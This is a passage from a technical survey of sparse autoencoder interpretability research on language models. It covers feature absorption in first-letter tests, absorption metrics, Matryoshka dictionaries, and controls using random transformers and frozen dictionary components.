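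Gemma 3 1B is the exception among the Gemma models. With Gemma Scope, only 9 of 26 layers show a significant effect and recovery is 91 percent, close to Llama Scope. With the BatchTopK dictionaries, recovery on the same model is 68 percent, so the choice of dictionary matters here. These Gemma Scope dictionaries presumably come from *Gemma Scope 2*, since the original release by Lieberum and colleagues covers only Gemma 2. For the second release, Google changed the sparsity penalty, added a penalty on latents that fire very often and used Matryoshka training. The study counts both releases as one family.

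The BatchTopK family has a similar complication, because its dictionaries may be nested. Their width and number of layers match those of the Matryoshka dictionaries in *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, an informal release for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. If these are the same dictionaries, a comparison with the original Gemma Scope reflects differences in nesting, width and training text as well as activation function.

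Cho and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the activation function. They collected 627 pairs of latents, one from BatchTopK and one from Gemma Scope, that had the same target token in the same layer of the same model. On average, deleting the BatchTopK latent did more damage than deleting the Gemma Scope one. They then compared TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries of equal width at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, where deleting the JumpReLU latents did more damage. They infer that some part of the training other than the activation function must contribute to the differences between families.

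In TopK dictionaries for that layer, the effect of deleting a latent depends partly on sparsity, which the researcher chooses. The average effect was −0.152 with 25 active latents and −0.036 with 100, because each latent has to carry more of the activation when fewer can be active. JumpReLU dictionaries showed no such trend.

The study tested no Llama Scope dictionary on a Gemma model and no other dictionary family on Llama, so no direct comparison supports its claim that Llama Scope latents are redundant "on the same base model". Even within Llama Scope, the median effect is about 120 times larger in Llama than in the DeepSeek model.

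GPT-2's embedding site would allow a stricter experiment because the effect of removing a token there is known exactly. A researcher could replace the embedding row for " Obama" with the average of all token rows and record how every next-token probability changes, then restore the row and delete the " Obama" latent. If the latent stands for the token, the two sets of changes should be nearly the same.

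## First-letter tests of absorption in language models

A token latent only has to cover one vocabulary entry, but many useful features would have to cover thousands. A token's first letter is a convenient example because the vocabulary gives the correct label for every token. A language model receives " short" as one row of the embedding matrix, not as letters, so it has to learn from its training text that this row stands for a word beginning with S.

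Chanin and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B names a token's first letter accurately regardless of the token's length, but spells whole tokens less accurately as they get longer. They then looked for first-letter latents in the model's *Gemma Scope* residual-stream dictionaries, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

### From a probe to a latent

The test uses only tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each one goes at the end of a prompt with solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and the researchers record the activation at the token itself. The procedure has five steps:

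1. Train a linear probe for each letter on 80 percent of the tokens. A probe is a simple classifier, here a direction in the residual stream that separates tokens starting with that letter from all others.
2. For each probe, find the latent whose encoder direction has the highest cosine with it.
3. Measure the precision and recall of these 26 latents on the remaining 20 percent of the tokens.
4. Allow more latents per letter, one at a time, to see whether the letter has split.
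5. Find tokens that the probe classifies correctly but all the letter's latents miss. Delete the active latents there one by one to see which of them carries the letter.

For most letters, one or two latents stood out clearly from the rest. Choosing the latent that classified best on its own gave nearly the same results as choosing the one closest to the probe.

No dictionary matched the probes' F1, but that alone is weak evidence against the dictionaries because the probes learned from the correct labels. The latents' errors are more informative. At a low L0, the latents rarely fired on tokens starting with the wrong letter but missed many starting with the right one. At a high L0, they caught more of the right tokens but also fired on many wrong ones, as in the experiments with planted features. On average, F1 was best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in later layers.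 The best L0 varied by letter, however, and the latent for the rare letter Z did best at the lowest L0.

### Capital L and lower-case l

The clearest example of splitting comes from the first block's output. In the layer-0 dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, two latents match the probe for L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with lower-case "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with capital "L".

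Chanin and colleagues detected such cases by training classifiers that could use only $k$ latents. For the letter L, adding a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, F1 stayed roughly constant as $k$ increased. They count an extra latent as a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, and by this standard sparser dictionaries split letters more often.

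The strongest examples for latent 7112 include the token "la" in the middle of the word "naplaćuje". The latent therefore responds to the first letter of the token rather than of the word, which makes sense so early in the model.

Chanin and colleagues don't regard this kind of splitting as a problem, because both latents are easy to identify. Chanin later pointed out that a model might really represent "starts with L" as two features, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. If so, the dictionary would have recovered both, and the test would be wrong to treat them as one.

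### The latent that misses "short"

The main example of absorption comes from layer 3, in a dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most of these tokens but not on " short", although the probe classifies " short" correctly and the model can name its first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires on " short" instead.

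| | Latent 6510 | Latent 1085 |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on | most tokens starting with S | "short", "SHORT" and other variants |
| Cosine of its decoder direction with the S probe | about 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Relative strength when it fires | 1 | about 5 |
| Resulting contribution to the S direction | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

Latent 1085 points only slightly towards S, but it fires so strongly that it adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 does elsewhere.

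To find out whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers deleted the active latents one at a time and measured the correct letter's score minus the average score of the other 25. Deleting latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, which reduces the odds of S over a typical other letter by a factor of about 400. Deleting any other latent changed the difference by well under 0.5.

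The model's answer depends on the S component of the "short" latent, latent 1085. Deleting the whole latent also removes information about which word is present, and that alone could spoil any answer about the word. Chanin and colleagues tested this by deleting everything in the latent's contribution except the S component, and the effect disappeared.

Absorption may also explain why editing the letter works only for some tokens. The researchers set the latent for a token's true first letter to zero and gave the latent for another letter its usual strength. In the best dictionaries, from layers 7 to 9, this often made the model name the new letter, but the edit worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. If the "short" latent also encodes the initial S, switching off the general S latent can't remove that information. Checking whether the tokens that resisted editing were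 the absorbed ones would test this explanation.

### Absorption rates by layer, width and L0

Chanin and colleagues turned the case of "short" into a general measure:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

A token counts as absorbed if the probe gets its first letter right, none of the letter's latents activate, and one other latent clearly represents the letter. That latent's cosine similarity with the probe must be above 0.025, and deleting it must do at least 1.0 more damage than deleting any other latent. To save time, the researchers approximated the effects of deleting latents and checked at most 200 tokens per letter that the letter's latents missed.

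They found absorption in every dictionary they tested. These included dictionaries with an L1 penalty for the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, as well as TopK dictionaries for Llama. They present the rates as plots, which show these patterns:

- **Width:** wider dictionaries have higher rates.
- **L0:** rates are higher when fewer latents are active.
- **Letter:** rates vary widely between letters, and the most affected letters differ from one dictionary to another.
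- **Layer:** there is no obvious trend from layer 0 to layer 17. After that, the test stops working because attention has already copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer.

The first two patterns fit the claim that sparsity pushes dictionaries towards token latents, and the absorbing latents usually respond to variants of a single word. Absorption lets one latent fire where two otherwise would, which matters more when few latents can be active.

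The lack of a trend across layers fits less well, because we might expect the most absorption at the first block's output, where the current token accounts for much of the activation. Dooms and Wilhelm found that deeper activations also depend heavily on the current token, which may be why there is no trend. The test may also miss cases in layer 0, because Gemma 2 2B's 25 later blocks may recover the first letter from whatever remains of the token after the deletion.

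The test could also count too many cases there. The rate doesn't include the second deletion experiment from the "short" example, so a latent could qualify because deleting it removes the word's identity. The cosine requirement is a weak safeguard, because about 11 percent of random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. However, most absorbing latents have a cosine between 0.05 and 0.15, which is less likely to occur by chance. Chanin and colleagues think the rate is too low overall, because it ignores cases where the letter's main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction.

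The absorption rate also weights every token in the test equally, however common it is in text. Suppose 16,384 latents each stood for a different one of the 16,384 most common tokens in Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000. Those tokens would make up 6 percent of the vocabulary but, under Zipf's law, about 79 percent of running text. So a low absorption rate is compatible with frequent gaps in ordinary text.

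### The SAEBench version

The weak firing that the original measure ignores also occurs in toy models. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of a parent feature vary, its latent sometimes still fired when the child feature was present. With the parent at full strength, the latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00, and it stopped firing only when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for dictionaries, adapted the measure to include such partial absorption. They also dropped the deletion step, so that the test works in every layer. Their version compares how much of the letter's direction comes from different latents. If $p$ is the probe direction, a latent with activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ contributes $a_i\,d_i \cdot p$. When the letter's main latents contribute less than the activation itself contains,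 the score for that token is

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

where $M$ is the contribution of the main latents and $A$ is that of the absorbing ones. Suppose that an activation contains 10 units of the S direction, of which the S latent supplies 6 and other latents supply 4. The score is then 0.4. Under the original measure, this token wouldn't count at all because the S latent is active.

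The new measure is more sensitive, but it no longer tests whether the absorbed direction affects the model's answer. By default, it also sets the minimum cosine for absorbing latents to −1 and the limit on their number to the size of the whole dictionary, so any other latent that happens to add a little of the letter's direction counts. If the S latent supplied 9 units of that direction and ten unrelated latents each added 0.1 by chance, the score would be 0.1 without any real absorption. The formula leaves out latents that subtract from the direction, so they don't offset these chance contributions.

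Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, mostly for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka dictionaries had the least absorption and ReLU dictionaries the most. As the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, absorption clearly increased in every design except Matryoshka, where it rose only slightly. Absorption also rose with the number of latents in *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, which had up to a million. A higher L0 reduced absorption in the dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues trained.

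The earliest of these dictionaries came from layer 5, so the ranking of designs may not hold at the embedding site or the first block's output. It may not hold for small models either. On Pythia-160M, the tests that rely on known concepts gave substantially different patterns, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to weaker representations of things like spelling.

GPT-2 small is about the size of Pythia-160M, but *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still ran the test on GPT-2 dictionaries with 24,576 decoder directions. It dealt with the problem by keeping only letters whose probe had an F1 above 0.6. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a hierarchical dictionary, instead filters the latents, counting one as a first-letter latent only if its own F1 is above 0.4. Because of such differences, absorption scores from separate studies aren't directly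 comparable.

### Nested dictionaries and their costs

Absorption also occurs in features unrelated to spelling. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports it in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Sue" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent.

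Matryoshka training makes such gaps expensive. Take the earlier toy example, in which the activation on "short" is $s+t$, and suppose that the small inner dictionary has the S latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent fires, the inner reconstruction misses only $t$ and has a squared error of 1. If it stays silent, the inner reconstruction misses both parts and the error is 2. With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ at both levels, absorption now changes the total loss by

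$$1 - 1.59\,\lambda$$

so it pays only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.63. In an ordinary dictionary, it pays for any penalty above zero. When Bussmann and colleagues trained both types on artificial features arranged in a tree, the Matryoshka dictionary's parent latents stayed active alongside their children, while the ordinary dictionary's did not.

The protection depends on the general latent being in an inner dictionary and the specific one being outside it. At typical L0 values, Matryoshka dictionaries reconstruct activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK ones. Above an L0 of 200, they often lose their advantage on the other tests. Chanin and colleagues tried to limit hedging in the inner dictionaries by adjusting how much each level counts in the loss. This improved the balance between absorption and hedging but eliminated neither.

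It is hard to say whether less absorption makes a dictionary better overall, because many of the other tests are unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka dictionaries were also good at removing unwanted correlations from a classifier. In his audit of SAEBench, Chanin found that the score for removing these correlations can get worse as a dictionary trains, and that at some settings it ranks dictionaries in the wrong order on artificial data. He also compared four similar Matryoshka variants, training each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Chanin left absorption out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than measuring general quality.

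A dictionary can also have a low absorption score without recovering tokens. One with 26 perfect letter latents and no token latents would have no absorption, but it couldn't distinguish " short" from " snake". By contrast, a latent along the embedding row of " short" recovers the token but absorbs the letter. To do well on both tests, a dictionary needs a general S latent and a " short" latent that adds only what is specific to the word. The " short" latent would then match the embedding row less closely, which may be one reason why the single-token latents that Cho and colleagues studied in GPT-2 only partially matched their tokens' embeddings.

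### Is the dictionary wrong, or the label?

Chanin and colleagues consider absorption a failure of the dictionary. Someone who reads the top examples of latent 6510 would reasonably label it "starts with S" without knowing that it fails to activate on " short". This gap is harmless for spelling, but a similar one in a latent for bias or deception could matter a great deal. Absorption also makes it harder to trace how a model reaches an answer, because the explanation has to include many more latents.

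Alternatively, the dictionary could be an efficient code that people have labelled badly. Latent 6510 would then mean "starts with S and has no latent of its own". The information about the letter would still be there, but we would have to add up the contributions of all active latents to read it.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when it is cheaper to use a general latent than specific ones. They use "absorption" the other way round, for a parent latent that replaces its children. In their model, each child feature is the sum of a shared parent direction and a part of its own with length $\alpha$, and $k$ children are present at once. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, the two options cost

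$$\text{one latent per child: } \lambda k \qquad\qquad \text{one parent latent: } \lambda + \alpha^2 k$$

The parent latent gives a lower loss when $\lambda$ is above $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. For two children this threshold is $2\alpha^2$, and it falls towards $\alpha^2$ as $k$ grows.

A text position holds only one token, however, so $k$ is 1 for a family such as "tokens that start with S". A token latent then adds $\lambda$ to the loss and a letter latent adds $\lambda + \alpha^2$, so the token latent gives a lower loss at any penalty. Firing both would add $2\lambda$. Under these assumptions, an efficient dictionary with enough latents would give every token its own latent and have no letter latents. A smaller dictionary would keep general latents for the tokens left over. This agrees with the finding that absorption increases with width.

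Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on families of word meanings, such as a category and its members, not on letters. In dictionaries for Pythia-160M, the decoder directions followed the predicted pattern in layers 6 and 11 but not in layer 3. The results therefore don't directly support the theory in the first layers.

If the dictionary is an efficient code, an S latent should miss mainly tokens that have their own latents, mostly common ones, and the contributions of all active latents should still add up to nearly the full S direction. If absorption is a failure in the sense that matters to users, the tokens the S latent misses should be unpredictable from its own examples, and tools that rely on that latent alone should fail on some tokens.

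The evidence so far supports both sets of expectations. The "short" latent supplies about as much of the S direction as the general latent does elsewhere, so the code loses little information. But editing the general latents leaves some tokens unchanged, so a single latent isn't a reliable way to control the letter information. The deletion experiments also show that the model uses an S component within " short". This suggests that "starts with S" is a feature the model shares across tokens, while "starts with S and has no latent of its own" describes only the dictionary. The dictionary therefore works for compression but misses part of this feature of the model.

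It is still unclear how arbitrary the gaps are. To test this, a researcher could train several dictionaries on the same activations from different random starts and list the tokens that each S latent misses. If the lists agreed and consisted mostly of common words, token frequency could predict the gaps. If each dictionary missed different words, a corrected label for one dictionary's S latent would not apply to another's.

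## Comparisons with untrained models and random dictionaries

If a latent fires on every " short" and on nothing else, the dictionary has found a token, but the model need not have learned anything, because the token was already in its input. As controls, researchers can train a dictionary on a model with random weights or apply a dictionary with random parts to an ordinary model. A result that also appears in one of these controls is weak evidence of learned computation.

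### Why a random transformer still carries tokens

If we replaced every weight in GPT-2 with a random number, the embedding table would still have one row per token. The token " Obama" would get the same row every time it appeared, so a dictionary could still learn that row.

The token would also remain visible after many random blocks. We can write the residual stream for token $v$ in context $c$ as

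$$x = T(v) + C(v,c)$$

where $T(v)$ is the token's average activation over all contexts and $C(v,c)$ is the deviation from it. Random weights have no reason to give two tokens the same average, so each token keeps a recognisable direction.

In a transformer with random weights, the context's contribution to an activation can be small. If the weights are small, an attention head attends about equally to all earlier positions, so it roughly averages their vectors. The average of 100 vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other, is only a tenth as long as each of them, so the current token's contribution is large by comparison.

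### Randomising the Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. An earlier version of the study had the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They compared five versions of each model:

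| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | trained | random |
| Fully randomised | random | random |
| Step 0 | as before training | as before training |
| Control | a new random vector at every occurrence | trained |

The two randomised versions use new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained matrices they replace. Step 0 is the model before training, when its weights could have a very different scale. The version with trained embeddings also keeps the trained unembedding matrix.

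Heap and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at several depths, using 100 million tokens of web text, 32 active latents and 64 latents per residual stream dimension. Each dictionary therefore had 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the largest model's dictionaries had about five latents per token.

Interpretability was measured on 100 latents sampled from each dictionary. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from the examples where the latent fired most strongly. The model was then given texts with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the latent fires on those tokens. The score is an AUC, so 0.5 is chance.

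The trained and randomised models had similar scores across sizes and layers, while the control scored far lower. Scores generally fell with depth in models of up to 410 million parameters. They rose with model size in every version except the control, and Heap and colleagues tentatively attribute this rise to larger dictionaries having more specific latents.

The control uses trained weights but gives " Obama" a different random vector each time it appears, so no latent can learn to recognise it. The scores stayed largely intact without training but not without consistent token vectors, which suggests that they depend more on those vectors than on training. The comparison is imperfect, because a trained model also can't do its usual computation on random vectors.

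In the early layers, even a poor dictionary can score well on interpretability. Pythia-1B dictionaries trained on only one million tokens reconstructed activations much less accurately than those trained on more data, yet their interpretability scores were only slightly lower in the earliest layers and dropped sharply in later ones. A high score near the input is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is well trained, let alone that the model has learned the computation.

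### Keeping the trained embeddings

The version with trained embeddings matters most for the first layers. At Pythia's embedding site, its activations are identical to those of the fully trained model, because the residual stream there contains only rows of the embedding table. No dictionary for that site can therefore be used to determine whether the blocks above it were trained.

The same holds for GPT-2 if we keep the token and position tables. Chughtai and Lau's full pass through the 6.4 million embeddings would give an identical result if all twelve blocks were random. We can therefore learn from their latents what the tables contain, but not how the model uses that information.

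The tables are still learned, including the similarities between rows that can lead one latent to cover several surnames or number words. In the fully randomised model, " two" is no closer to " three" than to " Obama". Comparing the two versions could therefore show which groups of tokens come from the embedding table. The interpretability scores don't show this, because they measure how well an explanation predicts a latent's activations, whatever the latent represents.

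### Nine latents from random models

For Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues published a few randomly chosen latents from each version. In the nine from the randomised and step-0 models, the strongest examples of each latent were all on a single token:

| Version | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | "trainers", "papers", "Fest" |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | "lat", "small", "tasks" |
| Fully randomised | "Pul", "Stark", "Christian" |

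The "lat" latent comes from layer 28 of 32, so token identity had survived nearly the whole random network.

The explanations are often more abstract than the latents they describe. The "Stark" latent fires in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the language model described it as representing individuals or entities with authority over something. It also described the "small" latent as representing adjectives of size or the things they describe, although the latent fired on the word "small" in every published example.

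In the trained model, a latent from the first layer fired on "Security", much like the latents from the random models. The strongest examples for a latent from layer 8, however, were all on "Development" or "Authority" in phrases that began with "Economic Development". This latent may depend on the earlier word, although a few examples aren't enough to establish that. By contrast, the "papers" latent fired after words as different as "abrasive" and "your".

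### Token entropy

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation is spread over the vocabulary. Let $p(v)$ be the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its strongest examples. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

A latent that fires only on " Obama" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

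Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, and in the control it was high throughout. Entropy therefore showed a difference that did not appear in the average interpretability scores.

The rise with depth may not hold for every model. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used similar measures on Gemma 3 4B and found that latents depended less on particular tokens in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

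Entropy is also an imperfect measure of abstraction. Consider four hypothetical latents:

| What the latent fires on | Entropy |
|---|---|
| every " Obama" | 0 |
| " Obama", but only after " Barack" | 0 |
| the ten numbers 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93 | 3.3 |
| ten unrelated tokens | 3.3 |

The input-bigram latent has the same entropy as the plain token latent, although it depends on information from an earlier position. The latent for a shared last digit has the same entropy as an arbitrary mixture. So we can't tell from entropy alone, whether low or high, if a latent reflects learned computation.

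Combining entropy with the interpretability score is more informative than using either alone. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, latents that fired on many different tokens generally had poor explanations. In the trained model, some latents that fired on many tokens had good explanations. These are better candidates for learned structure than latents chosen by one measure. They could include the last-digit latent but should exclude the arbitrary mixture.

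### Superposition without training

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why dictionaries work on random networks. One is that the input already consists of a few active features, and random weights preserve this structure. If $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of mostly zero feature strengths and the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions change, but the same features are active, with the same strengths.

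The other reason is that a random network can add apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed several data sets through a random two-layer MLP and trained dictionaries on the results. Two of these data sets were GloVe word vectors (an older kind of word embedding) and Gaussian noise with no planted features. For both, the MLP's outputs were easier to reconstruct with sparse activations than its inputs were. So if a dictionary works better after the first MLP than before it, this alone doesn't show that the MLP has learned to separate features. The researchers don't know which of the two reasons matters more in random transformers.

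### Were the results a surprise?

Bricken and colleagues tried a version of this control in 2023, training a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights. The forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* quotes their account. Many of the dictionary's latents were single-token ones, such as those for "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations more structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

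One commenter in the discussion argued that the scores are similar probably because of single-token latents, which are easiest for a language model to explain. Another expected latents from random models to look much worse than those from trained models on closer inspection. Heap and colleagues' examples and entropy results support both views, and they explicitly don't claim that dictionaries fail to capture anything learned. They extend the 2023 control to many layers and model sizes, and show that the average score doesn't capture the difference between latents from trained and random models.

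Token latents still describe something real, since the activations do contain the tokens. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help to explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which its own computations use. A token latent is clearly a feature of the activations, but showing that it is also a feature of the model takes further evidence, such as a deletion experiment. The two are also confused well beyond the early layers. Ma and colleagues inserted a few tokens associated with supposed reasoning latents into text without reasoning, and 45 to 90 percent of the latents responded, depending on the model, layer and data.

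### Dictionaries with frozen parts

A random transformer tests whether a result needs a trained model. To test whether it needs a fully trained dictionary, Korznikov and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model and prevented part of the dictionary from learning. They used three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
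- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries with 73,728 latents. The next table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160, averaged over three random starts. Probing measures how accurately a single latent can identify a property of a text, such as its language. Chance accuracy is 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one attribute of an entity without altering the others.

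| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatically written explanations scored 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, about 30 percent of latents still scored above 0.7.

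Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match fully trained dictionaries, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing. Across all their models and layers, the fully trained dictionary explained significantly more variance than the baseline in all 30 comparisons, and it did significantly better on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. Where the gap is small, the measure may be too noisy to detect it, because Chanin found that SAEBench scores vary more than expected even between repeated tests of the same dictionary.

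The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its latents have practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature. But a latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction. A random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with the feature. Training can therefore bring the latent much closer to the feature than chance would, and the encoder is free to learn when the latent should fire.

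The frozen-encoder and frozen-decoder baselines are stricter. They show that a dictionary can do fairly well on probing and editing tests even when its encoder or decoder is random.

### Recovery and explained variance

The planted-feature test mentioned earlier, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, comes from the same study. Korznikov and colleagues gave each dictionary the correct number of latents and the correct L0. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with a decoder direction was above 0.8.

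When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. When the frequencies varied widely, all four types of dictionary explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered far fewer. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common features.

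If recovery depended only on frequency, a recovery rate of 7 to 9 percent would correspond to the features present in roughly 3 percent of samples or more. The latent for "one" in Bloom's dictionary of GPT-2's embeddings fires nearly 200 times less often than that, which is another reason to doubt that recovery rates from planted features hold for those embeddings.

TopK's advantage did not extend to real activations, where its frozen baselines were again competitive. The ranking of the other types is also uncertain. On *SynthSAEBench*, Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka dictionaries matched the planted directions least well, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka dictionaries detected the features best. The two groups used different scores and training settings.

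### A random encoder can find tokens

Korznikov and colleagues tested only middle layers. At GPT-2's embedding site, a frozen encoder could do surprisingly well if we ignore position. Suppose we calculate $e \cdot W_E[v]$ for a random encoder direction $e$ and all 50,257 tokens. With a threshold between the two highest values, the latent fires on every occurrence of the token with the highest value and on nothing else, so it has perfect precision and recall. The best decoder direction is that token's embedding row, up to a constant, and the decoder can learn it.

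If every token were equally likely to activate a random encoder direction most strongly, 24,576 such directions would cover about 19,400 different tokens. Training wouldn't necessarily produce such high thresholds, and GPT-2's position embeddings would disturb some of these latents. Still, the example shows that even perfect single-token latents don't require a trained encoder.

Which tokens have a latent is a better sign of training. The random encoder is more likely to have latents for tokens with long or unusual embedding rows, regardless of how often those tokens appear in text. The single-token latents that Cho and colleagues found in Bloom's dictionary were about ten times denser among the 10,000 most common tokens than among the rest, as we would expect if training had reduced the average error.

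A sparse autoencoder with a frozen random decoder would fail a test that compares decoder directions with token embeddings. The closest of 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with a given token's embedding. Cho and colleagues' single-token latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 with the embeddings of their top tokens, which random directions can't explain. A sparse autoencoder trained on a random transformer could still pass the test, though, because its latents could also match the rows of a random embedding table.

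### Which first-layer findings need a trained model

The random-transformer control affects some earlier findings differently from others. The table gives the results we should expect from a model with random weights, based on how the models work. "Embeddings kept" means that the token and position tables and the unembedding keep their trained weights.

| Finding | Fully random | Embeddings kept |
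|---|---|---|
| Latents for single tokens | yes | yes |
| GPT-2 latents for single positions | yes | yes |
| GPT-2 latents for ranges of positions | no | yes |
| Latents for related tokens, such as surnames | no | yes |
| Shared latents for a first letter or last digit | no | possibly |
| A " Barack" latent that raises " Obama" | no | partly |
| Latents specific to pairs such as "social security" | weak at most | weak at most |
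| Separate latents for "the" in different subjects, with fitting next words | no | no |

One commenter in the forum discussion argued that a random transformer would have no positional latents. That is plausible for Pythia, which has no position table, but a random version of GPT-2 would still add a different vector at each position. But the rows of its position table would no longer be similar for neighbouring positions, so a dictionary would gain little by covering several positions with one latent. The dictionary would probably need about 128 positional latents instead of the roughly 50 that Chughtai and Lau found. Latents that cover a range of positions are therefore evidence that the model learned something, but only in its position table.

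When the embeddings are trained and the blocks are random, the " Barack" latent can still raise the score of " Obama", because the random blocks add noise but don't remove the direct path from the embedding to the output. For the same reason, deleting a latent that points along a token's embedding row could still lower that token's score in a partly random GPT-2.

Input-bigram latents are better evidence of learning in the first block. Randomly initialized attention has no systematic preference for the previous position, so a latent for "social security" would respond about as strongly if "social" appeared much earlier. But the phrase test by Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best of 262,144 latents for each phrase, and some of that many may do well by chance. A transcoder of the same size with a frozen encoder would show how much of the high score comes from this selection.

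First letters and last digits provide the strongest evidence of learned structure shared across tokens. With random embeddings, a probe trained on some tokens would do no better than chance at predicting the letter or digit of the others, but Gould and colleagues' last-digit classifier was correct for most of the tokens left out of its training. This structure must come from training, but the embedding table may already contain it before the first MLP. Randomising only that MLP and repeating the test would show how much it contributes.
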